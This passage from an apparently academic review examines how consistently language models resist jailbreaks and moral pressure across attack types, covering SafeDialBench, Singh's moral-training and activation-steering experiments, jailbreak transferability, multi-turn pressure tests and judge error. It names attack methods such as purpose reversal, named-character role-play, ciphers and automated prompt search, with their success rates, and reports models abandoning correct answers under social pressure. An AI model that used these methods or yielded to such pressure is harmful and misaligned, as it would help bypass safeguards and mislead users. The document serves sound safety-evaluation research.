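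Chaudhari turns the results into verdicts on whether a system is ready for use. Gemini passed for healthcare, the field with the strictest limits, even though it may have ignored how much harm each option would do. He describes these verdicts as engineering tools, not formal certification.

He proposes further experiments that vary how precisely the prompt states the numbers. A more direct test would be to agree on a rule for weighing the consequences, work out which action the rule favours before and after each perturbation, and score the model's choices against those actions.

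### SafeDialBench

The stress test and the robustness system both rely on rewritten or recalculated dilemmas. *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) instead uses harmful requests in longer conversations and has a judge rate consistency directly. It contains 4,053 dialogues in Chinese and English, each three to ten turns long. The dialogues cover six subjects, including fairness, legality and privacy, and use seven attack methods.

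Human annotators wrote the user's side of each dialogue while a language model (GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM) replied. The annotators followed a chosen attack method and adapted each message to the model's last reply. Reviewers then checked the dialogues for quality and for how well the attack worked.

When Cao and colleagues test another model, they give it the recorded dialogue up to a certain point and ask for the next reply. Every model therefore faces the same attack, which makes comparison easier. But the earlier replies in the dialogue came from a different model. If the tested model refuses in turn 3, its refusal does not appear in turn 4, where the recorded assistant may already have started to help. The test can therefore show whether a model will take a stance partway through another model's conversation, but not whether it would stick to a stance it had already taken.

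A judge model, usually GPT-3.5 Turbo, gives each reply three ratings from 1 to 10, for identifying the risk, handling it and staying consistent. The lowest rating for any turn becomes the score for the whole dialogue, since a single unsafe answer can cause harm. A score below 7 counts as a successful attack. On a sample of 100 dialogues, the judge's consistency ratings agreed with those of human experts 81% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another.

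Scoring a dialogue by its lowest rating makes longer dialogues more likely to fail. If each reply has an independent 10% chance of being rated below 7, a three-turn dialogue fails 27% of the time and a ten-turn dialogue fails 65% of the time. Comparing attack methods by this measure is fair only if their dialogues are about equally long.

### What the consistency rating covers

Cao and colleagues define consistency as the stability of a model's safety stance across scenarios, under continued pressure, and against misleading logic. Under their guidelines, a model should apply the same standard of refusal from turn to turn, treat different groups of people similarly, give clear reasons for its moral positions, and resist threats and probing.

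A high rating means that the judge found the model steady within one conversation, which is narrower than consistency across attack types. The judge sees only one dialogue at a time, and each dialogue is built around one attack method. The rating therefore cannot show whether a model that resisted a false argument would also have resisted the same request in a role-play, and it usually cannot show whether the model would have treated another group of people the same way.

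The ratings also do little to separate strong models from weak ones. Across 18 models and six subjects, the average consistency ratings all lie between 6.65 and 7.97. Baichuan2-7B-Chat had the highest attack success rate, at 69.60%, and GPT-4o had the lowest. Yet their consistency ratings, averaged over the six subjects, are 7.29 for Baichuan and 7.30 for GPT-4o.

An average can hide failures that the success rate counts. A model that scores 5 on half the dialogues and 9 on the others fails half the time, but its average of 7 is the same as that of a model that scores 7 on every dialogue and never fails. The success rate may also include failures to identify or handle a risk, which the consistency rating does not cover.

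### Results by attack method

Unlike the stress test, SafeDialBench provides a separate success rate for each attack method. Cao and colleagues give these rates for four models, and the last two rows of the table are calculated from them.

| Attack method | Kind of pressure | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference attack | Refers to the harmful matter only indirectly | 29% | 22% | 46% | 35% |
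| Scene construction | Gives the request a protective or worthy setting | 27% | 25% | 46% | 51% |
| Probing questions | Moves step by step towards sensitive matters | 38% | 30% | 44% | 35% |
| Topic change | Drifts from a harmless topic to a harmful one | 46% | 46% | 48% | 64% |
| Purpose reversal | Turns the aim of good advice around | 78% | 72% | 69% | 81% |
| Role-play | Gives the model a character to play | 40% | 40% | 46% | 51% |
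| Fallacy attack | Argues from false premises | 54% | 39% | 57% | 41% |
| Average of the seven | | 44.6% | 39.1% | 50.9% | 51.1% |
| Gap between attack types | | 51 points | 50 points | 25 points | 46 points |

GPT-4o has the smallest gap and the lowest worst case, at 69%. It also has the second-highest average, because it failed more than 40% of the time under every method. Qwen2.5-7B has the lowest average, but its worst case is three points higher than GPT-4o's and its gap is twice as large. A buyer deciding between the two would therefore choose Qwen based on the average but GPT-4o based on the gap or worst case.

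Purpose reversal was the most effective method against all four models, which came from different companies. In these dialogues, a user might ask how to calm a quarrel between spouses and then ask for the opposite. Knowing about this shared weakness could help developers.

Other parts of the paper do not fit these figures. In the main results, attacks had the lowest overall success rate against GPT-4o, but in this table the average for Qwen2.5-7B is almost 12 points lower than GPT-4o's. Cao and colleagues also say that topic change has little effect and that GPT-4o resists it well, but in the table it succeeded 48% of the time against GPT-4o and 64% against Llama. The comparisons may have used different samples of dialogues. Until someone explains the discrepancies, the ranking of the models is less secure than the finding about purpose reversal, which appears in both sets of results.

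The researchers also tracked the ratings from turn to turn under the fallacy attack. Ratings went up and down in the first three turns and dropped clearly after the fourth. Cao and colleagues see this as evidence that a misleading context gradually weakens a model's defences. Annotators may instead have saved the most harmful request for late in the dialogue, which would make the later turns harder. Sending that request without the earlier turns would help tell these explanations apart. If a model refused it then but complied at the end of the dialogue, the earlier turns would have made the difference.

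### The three methods side by side

None of these methods tests a model on the same question under every attack type, so none can give item-level consistency or a union failure rate. SafeDialBench's success rates, not its consistency rating, come closest to measuring resistance across attack types, but its requests differ from one attack method to another.

| | Adversarial Moral Stress Testing | Ethical Robustness Testing System | SafeDialBench |
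|---|---|---|---|
| Holds fixed | The underlying moral question, as far as the rewriting preserves it | The scenario and its two actions | The recorded dialogue, which is the same for every model |
| Varies | The mix and order of stressors, with more in each round | The numbers that describe what each action would do | The attack method, along with the request and often the subject |
| Rewards | Little toxic or risky wording and, by the published formula, many refusal phrases | The same choice and steady confidence, even if the stakes have changed | A high rating from the judge on the worst turn |
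| Results by attack type | None | Five of seven categories | All seven methods, for four models |

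## Whether one disposition lies behind resistance to different attacks

Anyone who infers alignment from consistency assumes that the same cause makes a model resist both persuasion and role-play. Training may instead have given the model separate habits, or a general tendency to hold its stance along with particular weak points.

If a single disposition lies behind resistance to different attacks, training that strengthens it should improve resistance to every attack type, including types absent from training. Models that do badly under one type should also do badly under the rest, and a change inside the model that restores resistance to one type should restore it to others. There is evidence on each prediction, but it comes from different models, and not all of it concerns ethics.

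### Moral training without attacks

Singh used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, to train three open models (Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. One version of each model received only the game's payoffs as its reward. A second also received a reward for moral actions. A third received the payoffs and a reward for moral reasoning, which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored from 0 to 4.

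None of these games contained an attack. Singh then gave the models his 30 scenarios, first plainly and then under the five attack types. The table shows how much each attack worsened the choices of the two Gemma models before and after training with the reward for reasoning.

| Attack type | 27B, untrained | 27B, trained | 9B, untrained | 9B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic argument | 0.164 | 0.015 | 0.172 | 0.036 |
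| Credentials | 0.181 | 0.008 | 0.192 | 0.022 |
| Fictional role-play | 0.217 | 0.093 | 0.196 | 0.221 |
| Direct order | 0.153 | 0.021 | 0.197 | 0.018 |
| Moral inversion | 0.097 | 0.018 | 0.143 | 0.007 |
| Mean degradation | 0.162 | 0.031 | 0.180 | 0.061 |

At 27B, mean degradation fell about fivefold and worst-case degradation about 2.3-fold. Rewarding moral actions worked equally well, with a mean of 0.032, while rewarding payoffs alone left the mean at 0.153. So a model trained to cooperate in a simple game became much more resistant to four kinds of pressure absent from its training. This is the study's best evidence for a general disposition, because training included no separate fixes for these attacks that could explain the result.

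Role-play was the exception, working slightly better against the 9B model after moral training than before, even though average attack success fell by two-thirds. The gap between attack types grew from 0.054 to 0.214. The training therefore made this model more robust on average but much less consistent.

The test used only thirty scenarios, and only Singh's group rated the options. Still, the 95% intervals for the 27B model's mean degradation do not overlap: 0.097 to 0.227 before training and about zero to 0.068 after it. Llama's mean degradation fell from 0.046 to 0.027, but its intervals overlap widely, and no single attack had a statistically significant effect even before training.

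### Better choices, worse verdicts

Singh also gave the models 200 questions from ETHICS, half on commonsense morality and half on duty. Moral training cut the 27B model's accuracy from 78.0% to 66.5%, and the trained model also did worse than the untrained one under each of the five attacks. Yet four of the attacks raised the trained model's accuracy, and moral inversion raised it to 75.5%. This may be because training biased the model towards one of the two answers and the attacks partly undid that bias.

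Verdicts and choices also diverged in the untrained model. The attack that cited credentials made its choices nearly five times worse on Singh's scale, but lowered its accuracy at telling right from wrong on ETHICS by only 1.5 points. The training seems to have strengthened a disposition that governs what the model does in a story, rather than its moral judgement in general. That disposition is narrower than the word "alignment" suggests. A tester who recorded only verdicts would have missed both the original weakness and the improvement.

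### The random-reward control

In a second experiment, Singh used only the 27B model, with 205 scenarios and five training runs per condition. This time a quarter of the training games included an attack. To test whether exposure to attacks was enough by itself, he trained some models with the same attacks but a random reward between 0 and 4.

| Training | Mean degradation | Degradation under role-play |
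|---|---|---|
| None | 0.175 | 0.220 |
| Random reward, no attacks | 0.177 | 0.227 |
| Random reward, with attacks | 0.168 | 0.220 |
| Reward for moral actions, with attacks | 0.045 | 0.156 |
| Reward for moral reasoning, with attacks | 0.030 | 0.122 |

Exposure made almost no difference without a meaningful reward. Singh concludes that the reward for reasoning worked because it had some moral structure. The improvement itself is hard to doubt because the sample was large.

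The control is weaker than it looks, because a random reward pushes a model in no consistent direction and so should leave it largely unchanged. Singh's measurements suggest that it did. On a scale where 1 means identical, the randomly rewarded model's internal representations had a similarity of 0.98 to the original's, compared with 0.82 after training with the reward for reasoning. A better control would consistently reward something unrelated to morality, such as tidy prose. Singh lists the lack of such a control among the study's limitations. He also concedes that nobody has compared Claude's scores with human moral judgements, so the model may have learned Claude's preferences.

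Training with a reward for moral actions reduced mean degradation by about three-quarters, even though the untrained model already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds and only 10 of 3,040 training responses earned the reward. Singh suggests that rare rewards can push training in a useful direction without visibly affecting the training curves. That may be so, but it is hard to say what the model learned until someone identifies which part of the training reduced the degradation.

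Most of the remaining weakness was in one kind of role-play. The trained model scored 0.048 when the attacker gave it a generic fictional part, almost the same as its 0.045 with no attack. It scored 0.167 and 0.151 when asked to play two named schemers from a television series, whom Singh had kept out of training. The models in the first experiment, which had not been trained on any attacks, showed the same difference between generic and named characters. A tester who used only generic characters would have concluded that training had dealt with role-play attacks.

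### One direction inside the model

A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. Singh calculated the average difference, called a direction, between the trained and untrained models' activations on the attacked prompts at layer 21 of 46. He then added this direction to the untrained model's activations as it ran, without further training, and mean degradation fell from 0.173 to 0.054. Full training had reduced it to 0.030, so the direction achieved 83% of that improvement.

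Singh reports that the direction recovered only 29% of the gap under role-play, and he infers that role-play works partly through a separate mechanism. But the two percentages measure different things. The 29% is the fall in the raw role-play score, from 0.280 to 0.198, while the 83% compares the effect of the direction with the effect of training. Training had itself left much of the role-play problem in place. With $D$ for degradation, the like-for-like figure for role-play is

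$$\frac{D_{\text{untrained}} - D_{\text{steered}}}{D_{\text{untrained}} - D_{\text{trained}}} = \frac{0.220 - 0.139}{0.220 - 0.122} \approx 0.83$$

The same calculation for all five attacks gives the last column below.

| Attack type | Untrained | Untrained, with the direction added | Trained | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic argument | 0.190 | 0.063 | 0.006 | 69% |
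| Credentials | 0.174 | 0.038 | under 0.01 | about 80% |
| Fictional role-play | 0.220 | 0.139 | 0.122 | 83% |
| Direct order | 0.197 | 0.013 | 0.009 | 98% |
| Moral inversion | 0.094 | 0.017 | 0.007 | 89% |

The direction reproduced the gains from training against role-play about as well as those against the other attacks, with role-play in the middle of the range. Singh's results are therefore stronger evidence than he claims that the resistance added by training has a shared cause. But part of the role-play problem was unaffected by either the training or the direction.

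Singh built the direction from prompts under all five attacks, so it is not very surprising that it helped against all five. He also chose the layer and strength of the intervention after looking at the data, though intervening at the layers he tried on either side had little or no effect. A stricter test would build the direction from four attack types and use it against the fifth.

His closest test of this is whether a direction computed without one attack type can still separate attacked prompts of that type from ordinary ones. He says it fails for role-play, where the two groups were 4.6 standard deviations apart, compared with 7.5 to 9.7 for the other attack types. But two bell curves 4.6 standard deviations apart overlap by only about 2%. Even a direction that separates the prompts well may not make the model resist attacks.

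Singh also tested 160 of the trained model's attention heads, small components that pass information between words, by removing them one at a time. Removing any one of 25 heads made the model's choices worse, and removing any one of 38 others made them better. He takes this as a sign of competing circuits. He ran the test only under role-play, so it cannot show that the other attacks depend on different heads.

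The experiment also produced an example of empty consistency. As Singh increased the strength of the intervention, mean degradation kept falling until it reached 0.000, by which point the model was giving no readable answers.

### A shared route and a shared cause

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) tested four small chat models with 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each effective type, they calculated the average change in a model's activations when the jailbreak was added to a request. They then subtracted this change from the model's activations while it responded to other types of jailbreak that had previously worked.

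Subtracting the vector for one type of jailbreak from a model's activations usually stopped jailbreaks of other types. Average success fell from 100% to between zero and 14%, depending on the model and the type, compared with 57% to 71% when a random vector of the same size was subtracted. The vectors for different types were also fairly similar, mostly scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The effect carried over between attacks that exploit competing objectives and attacks that exploit mismatched generalisation, the two causes that Wei and colleagues had proposed. In the 2026 version of their paper, Ball and colleagues say that diverse jailbreaks may exploit a common internal mechanism.

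That conclusion needs care, because attacks that share a route may not share a cause. Every successful jailbreak ends with the model complying instead of refusing. Arditi and colleagues (2024), whose work Ball and colleagues cite, found that a single direction largely controls whether a model refuses. If so, all successful attacks will look alike at that point, however they got there, and pushing the model back towards refusal will stop any of them. But the tester wants to know what made the model vulnerable to each attack. Different attacks may exploit different weaknesses, and fixing one weakness would then stop only some of them.

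Ball and colleagues looked for an earlier step that jailbreaks have in common. They suspected that jailbreaks work by making a request seem less harmful to the model. Effective jailbreaks did lower the model's internal sign of harm in most of the models, but the size of the drop was not clearly related to how well the jailbreak worked.

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) provides evidence against a shared cause. The researchers trained probes, simple programs that read a model's activations, to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. They took the ten most successful attacks, trained the probes on nine and tested them on the tenth. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing.

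The two findings are compatible. Probes that predict whether an attack will succeed have to detect whatever in the prompt makes it work, which seems to differ between attack types. Subtracting a direction acts on the later step where the model refuses or complies, and that step seems to be largely the same for all of them. The probes did better on a Mistral model without safety training. Perhaps safety training blocks the common ways past a model's refusals and leaves gaps specific to each attack, but one exception is not enough to establish that.

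Work from 2026 has not settled the question. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) studied a small model that reads images and text. A direction in the model's internal representations derived from one harm category, such as privacy violations, protected the model in four other categories almost as well as a general direction did. This suggests that the model fails in similar ways across harm categories, but the study did not test whether it also does so across attack types. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that jailbreak prompts and harmless prompts become easy to tell apart in a model's early layers, but left tests on more families of attack to future work.

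### Weaknesses that models share

If an attack that works on one model also works on others, the cause is probably not a gap in one developer's safety training. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied how attacks transfer between 20 open models. They applied 33 attacks to 313 harmful requests and took ten responses to each from every model. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represented 10,000 harmless prompts. An attack was more likely to transfer if it was strong against the original model and if the two models represented harmless text similarly.

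To test whether similar representations cause jailbreaks to transfer between models, the researchers took three pairs of models and trained one model in each pair to imitate the other's answers to harmless requests. In every pair, the models' representations became more alike and jailbreaks transferred more often, although the imitator had never seen the other model's answers to harmful requests. The researchers conclude that the weakness lies in how models represent text, and not only in safety training that missed some kinds of request.

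This is evidence of common causes between models, but it does not directly show that different attacks on one model share a cause. It is still relevant, because attacks that give the model a persona transferred between models far more often than attacks that use ciphers, according to the current version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. The researchers suggest that attacks in ordinary language exploit what models have in common, while ciphers depend on the quirks of a particular model. If they are right, resistance to personas and resistance to ciphers probably have at least partly different causes. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that jailbreaks made by directly altering a language model's internal activations did not transfer to other models.

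### Nine models under conversational pressure

The remaining prediction is that models weak under one kind of pressure will be weak under others. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested nine models that reason at length before answering. They asked 700 factual multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, they applied eight kinds of pressure, one per turn in the same conversation.

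Two of the eight pressures consisted of questioning the answer or disagreeing with it. Three were social: claimed expertise, a claimed majority and pretended agreement on a wrong answer. One suggested a wrong answer, and two used hurt feelings or rudeness. None included an argument. The first two columns of figures below count questions. The others count failures that the researchers attributed to each kind of pressure, with the number of pressures in brackets.

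| Model | Correct at first | Changed at least once | Questioning (2) | Social (3) | Suggestion (1) | Emotion or rudeness (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 664 | 347 | 109 | 121 | 41 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 643 | 260 | 63 | 86 | 28 | 83 |
| Qwen-3 | 629 | 128 | 48 | 30 | 9 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 640 | 103 | 33 | 31 | 12 | 27 |
| Grok-4.1 | 647 | 92 | 8 | 29 | 44 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 576 | 76 | 28 | 21 | 12 | 15 |
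| Grok-3 | 597 | 39 | 22 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 578 | 33 | 18 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| GPT-OSS | 621 | 30 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 10 |

The models faced all eight pressures on every question, so the share of answers that changed at least once, 52% for Claude 4.5 and 5% for GPT-OSS, is close to a union failure rate (the share of questions on which at least one attack succeeds). But a model that wavers under one pressure may be easier to move with the next, so the figures might have been lower if each pressure had been applied in a separate conversation. Most changes were temporary. The most common pattern in every model was to give a wrong answer for at least two turns and then return to the right one.

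Li and colleagues emphasise the models' different weak points and call robustness "multidimensional". Grok-4.1 is the clearest example. Suggesting a wrong answer caused 44 of its failures, more than for any other model, although Grok-4.1 had the fewest failures under simple questioning. The researchers also say that suggestion was the most or second most effective pressure against every model, but their counts do not seem to support this for Qwen-3 or Grok-3.

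The same table contains considerable evidence for a general factor. Claude 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 were among the three worst models in all four groups of pressure. Rank correlations, which measure how similarly two lists order the models, are between 0.80 and 0.90 among questioning, social pressure and emotional pressure. Suggestion's correlations with these three are lower, from 0.28 to 0.73, mainly because of Grok-4.1. The estimates are rough because they cover only nine models, and running all the pressures in one conversation probably raises the correlations, but unrelated habits would still be unlikely to produce this pattern.

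A model's confidence in its answer, an obvious candidate for the general factor, explained little about whether the answer changed. Li and colleagues measured confidence by the probability a model gave to the words of its own answer. This probability averaged 93.5% and was almost unrelated to whether the answer was right. Answers in the least confident third changed 9.3% of the time, compared with 6.2% in the most confident third.

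These scores do not carry over to ethics. The correct answer to an astronomy question is known, so a model is always wrong to abandon it without a reason. The same is not true of every moral verdict. Refusals differ again because developers train models specifically to refuse, so an attacker has to overcome that training as well as the model's opinion. Kim and Flanigan's nine models also reacted differently to pressure on factual and moral questions. Some of Li and colleagues' questions come from a set on moral scenarios, but the paper gives no separate results for them. The study does show that a generally steady model can still have a particular weak point, and others could repeat its method with refusals.

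### How much a mixture can predict

The most plausible account is a mixture of a general disposition and separate habits for different attacks. The results for role-play, Grok-4.1's weakness and the failure of the probes do not fit a general disposition alone. In Singh's first experiment, however, practice at cooperation improved resistance to attacks that the models had never met, which does not fit purely separate habits, and neither do the correlations in Li and colleagues' table. Separate habits can still dominate in some defences, as the tests of AlphaSteer described earlier show, because most of the protection went to attack families included in training. A mixture is also the easiest account to fit to any result unless someone says how large the general part is.

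A simple model shows why the size matters. Suppose that each model's resistance to an attack type is the sum of a general part, the same for every type, and a specific part, independent for each. Let $\rho$ be the share of the variation between models that comes from the general part. If a tester averages a model's results over $K$ attack types, the correlation between that average and the result under a new type is

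$$r = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.8, average resistance to five attack types has a correlation of 0.87 with resistance to a new type, and resistance to a single type has a correlation of 0.80. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the correlation is 0.45 with five types and 0.52 with twenty. It cannot exceed $\sqrt{\rho}$, which is 0.55 in that case, however many types the tester adds. Adding types makes the measurement of the general part of resistance more precise, but it doesn't measure the part specific to an attack missing from the set.

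The evidence contradicts the formula's assumption that all attack types are equally related. Named role-play, ciphers and suggested answers all seem somewhat less related to the other types. A tester learns more by adding an attack type like these than by adding another version of a pressure already in the set. Without role-play, Singh's trained 9B model would have had a mean degradation of 0.021, down from 0.176 before training, and no one could have predicted the 0.221 under role-play from the four remaining results.

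## Whether results for different attack types can be compared

A difference in results between attack types is evidence about a model only if the attacks were tested under comparable conditions. Testers often give one attack more attempts than another, carry it out more skilfully, or pair it with easier requests. The judge may also make more mistakes when scoring some attacks than others, and small samples can produce differences by chance. These faults can make a consistent model look inconsistent or hide a real weakness.

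### Unequal attempts

Suppose that two attacks each succeed 2% of the time per attempt, and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.02)^k$$

which is 2% for one attempt, 18% for ten and 64% for fifty. A tester who allows one attempt per request for persuasion and fifty for role-play would find a gap of 62 points between two equally strong attacks.

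Readers cannot use the formula in reverse to correct a published result, because a 2% success rate might instead mean that the attack always works on two requests in a hundred and never on the others. Fifty attempts would then still succeed on only 2% of requests. Testers therefore need to give every attack the same number of attempts, or publish the success rate at several numbers of attempts.

Attempts also differ in how many tokens (words and parts of words) the model has to process. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) introduced a framework called Security Cube and used it to compare 13 attacks, 5 defences and 4 automated judges. Against Llama-3-8B, the attack that used the fewest tokens disguises the request as a programming task. It used 889 tokens on average and succeeded 57.5% of the time. The attack that used the most, an automated search for effective wording, used 444,005 tokens,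 about 500 times as many, and succeeded 97.0% of the time.

Differences in effort explain little of the difference in success between attacks, though. Across all 13 attacks, the rank correlation between effort and success against this model is only about 0.22. The programming disguise follows a fixed template and usually had the same result each time, so repeating it 500 times would probably add little. Comparing attacks at equal effort helps a security team see what an attacker can achieve with that effort, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of pressure.

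### Unequal skill

Testing an attack type means choosing particular attacks to represent it. Security Cube includes one persuasion attack and several kinds of disguise, and the table gives their success rates against three models.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | o1-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 39.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| Disguise in a cipher | 20.5% | 0.5% | 42.5% |
| Disguise in another language | 47.0% | 2.0% | 17.0% |
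| Disguise as a programming task | 57.5% | 33.0% | 40.0% |

For both Llama and o1-mini, a tester who used only the cipher would conclude that the model resists disguise better than persuasion, while one who used only the programming task would conclude the opposite. Against Claude, every disguise worked better than persuasion, by 2 to 27.5 points depending on the disguise. A more skilful persuader might change the comparisons for all three models.

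Attackers also differ in what they can see. The automated search uses the probabilities that a model assigns to its next words, which some companies do not reveal. It succeeded at least 91% of the time against each of the five open models in the study, but no more than 5% of the time against four of the five closed ones. The search may have had less information about the closed models. Xu and colleagues credit the low rates to better safety training in recent models, which may be part of the explanation, but the search succeeded 95% of the time against Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025.

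An attack's strength also affects how effective a defence appears. Xu and colleagues score defences by the share of previously successful attacks that they prevent. By this measure, a retraining method called CircuitBreaker protected Llama-3-8B about equally well against the search (90%) and against random changes to the text (91%). But without the defence, the search had succeeded 97% of the time and the random changes only 11%, so with it they still succeeded about 10% and 1% of the time.

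Sometimes the attacker fails to attack at all. In a small pilot, *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to attack Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in conversation. The researchers specially trained the attacking model because ordinary models refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. The trained model still refused three times, always in conversations with Gemini. In longer trial runs, it drifted from its task and started thanking its target for thoughtful insights.

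The attack succeeded in 40% of conversations with Claude and 20% of those with Gemini, but Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues warn that the attacking model's refusals make these rates hard to compare. The small sample is a bigger problem, because the rates represent two successes in five conversations with Claude and one in five with Gemini. The warning about refusals also applies to comparisons between attack types. If an attacking model writes stories but refuses to write threats, its target will seem to resist threats. A tester can detect this by reading the attacker's messages and by trying each attack on a model known to be weak, since an attack that fails there too is probably a poor one.

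### Different requests and different settings

The same attack on the same model can give different results depending on what text the model has already processed. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses "operational state" for the condition that earlier context puts a model in. That context includes the conversation so far and the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model. A chatbot told to act as a maths tutor is in a different operational state from the same chatbot with no instructions.

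Park and colleagues tested seven older open models with three attacks, in a default state and in five states set by system prompts. Each system prompt gave the model a personality high in one of the "Big Five" traits from psychology, such as openness or agreeableness. None of these prompts was about safety, and the text of each attack was the same in every state. Without an attack, no harmful request succeeded in any state. The table gives the attack success rates for Llama-2-7B on 50 requests.

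| State | Rewriting by another model | Search using word probabilities | Evolving a human-written prompt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4% | 2% | 16% | 14 points |
| Openness | 2% | 14% | 16% | 14 points |
| Conscientiousness | 2% | 58% | 16% | 56 points |
| Extraversion | 8% | 16% | 18% | 10 points |
| Agreeableness | 0% | 10% | 18% | 18 points |
| Neuroticism | 0% | 44% | 18% | 44 points |

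In the default state, the search was the least effective of the three attacks. When the system prompt made the model conscientious, the search became by far the most effective, and the gap grew from 14 points to 56. The other two attacks hardly changed. A difference of 2 points in this table amounts to a single request, but chance could not plausibly explain a rise from 2% to 58%.

Role prompts can also cause such shifts. Park and colleagues tried 15 that people had shared online, for roles such as data analyst or English tutor. With these prompts, the search's success rate against the larger Llama-2-13B ranged from 4% to 64%, compared with 14% in the default state. Small differences in wording also mattered. The original agreeableness prompt lowered the rate for this model to 6%, while ten paraphrases of it raised the rate to 18.4% on average.

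The choice of requests can matter just as much. On two other sets of harmful requests, the search never succeeded against Llama-2-7B in any of the six states, so the jump to 58% did not recur. Park and colleagues used a simpler judge for those sets, which checks for refusal phrases, but such a judge usually counts too many successes, so it is unlikely to explain the zeros. A tester who tried one attack on the set that produced the 58% and a different attack on one of the other sets could find a large gap caused by the requests rather than the attacks.

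Park and colleagues propose a State Sensitivity Indicator, equal to 1 minus twice the standard deviation of the attack success rates across states. Like other measures of evenness, it needs to be read alongside the rates. Vicuna-7B scored 0.977 out of 1 under the search, even though the search succeeded against it at least 94% of the time in every state.

### Judges that err more on some attacks

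A judge can create a gap between attack types by making more mistakes on one than on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an ICML paper, tested this with 100 harmful requests, four open models and five attacks (counting repeated plain requests as one). An automated judge first flagged responses as harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 themselves and used a labelling service for the rest. When they checked 90 of the service's ratings, they agreed with 95% of its decisions about what was harmful.

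The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each model and attack. On average, the judges were right 53% or 57% of the time (the paper gives both figures), only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy varied between models and attacks. On plain requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B but 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

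The researchers also calculated the probability that another judge would score a harmful response higher than a harmless one. For Llama's responses, this probability ranged from 0.64 under one attack to 0.48 under another, and guessing would give 0.5. The attack with the lowest figure uses a judge's scores to improve itself, so it may have learned to produce text that judges score incorrectly.

The comparison with a coin flip applies only to responses that a judge had already flagged. Most responses to harmful requests are obvious refusals, so accuracy over all responses would be much higher. This may partly explain why judges did better in Security Cube. There, the judge LlamaGuard scored 0.90 on a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect, and the attack success rate based on its labels differed from the rate based on human labels by 8.33 points. A judge that combines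 several models came within 0.34 points. These differences can understate the judges' errors, because false alarms and misses cancel out in the total.

Flagged responses matter most because they determine the attack success rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports counts showing that 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses, or about 22%, were harmful. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses, but it also reports that the lowest ratings were the most common, which fits the counts. If the counts are right, most of the first judge's "successes" were false alarms.

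False alarms can create a gap between the measured success rates of two equally successful attacks. Suppose persuasion and a cipher each truly succeed 10% of the time, and the judge recognises 90% of real successes under both. But it wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses to persuasion and 10% of harmless responses to the cipher, perhaps because decoded text is often garbled.

| | Persuasion | Cipher |
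|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 10% | 10% |
| Success rate according to the judge | 10.8% | 18.0% |
| Share of flagged responses that are harmful | 83% | 50% |
| Judge's rate multiplied by that share | 9.0% | 9.0% |

The judge has produced a gap of 7.2 points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends the correction in the last row, which removes the gap but leaves both rates too low because it ignores the successes that the judge missed. A full correction also needs people to check some unflagged responses. If $r$ is the share of responses flagged, $\pi$ the share of flagged responses that are harmful, and $m$ the share of unflagged responses that are harmful, the true rate is

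$$r\pi + (1-r)m$$

More attempts also produce more false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand, and its errors are independent, it has a 10% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses and is almost certain to flag at least one of 10,000. One attack in the study used up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one of the paper's comparisons, this attack had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest afterwards.

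The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request, so that at least one is more likely to be a real success. This helps less if the judge keeps making the same mistake on a particular request. They also advise using requests that judges handle well. Keeping the best 41 of the 100 requests raised average accuracy to 70%, but the researchers chose those 41 using the same responses they measured accuracy on, so accuracy on new responses may be lower. A test limited to such requests also leaves out harms that are difficult to recognise.

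Adding judges only partly solves the problem, because judges often make the same mistakes. When only one of the other three judges was right, the fourth was right between 34% and 45% of the time, depending on the judge. A panel like the Italian Institute's could therefore agree on a wrong verdict. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that agreement between judges did not reliably mean they were correct.

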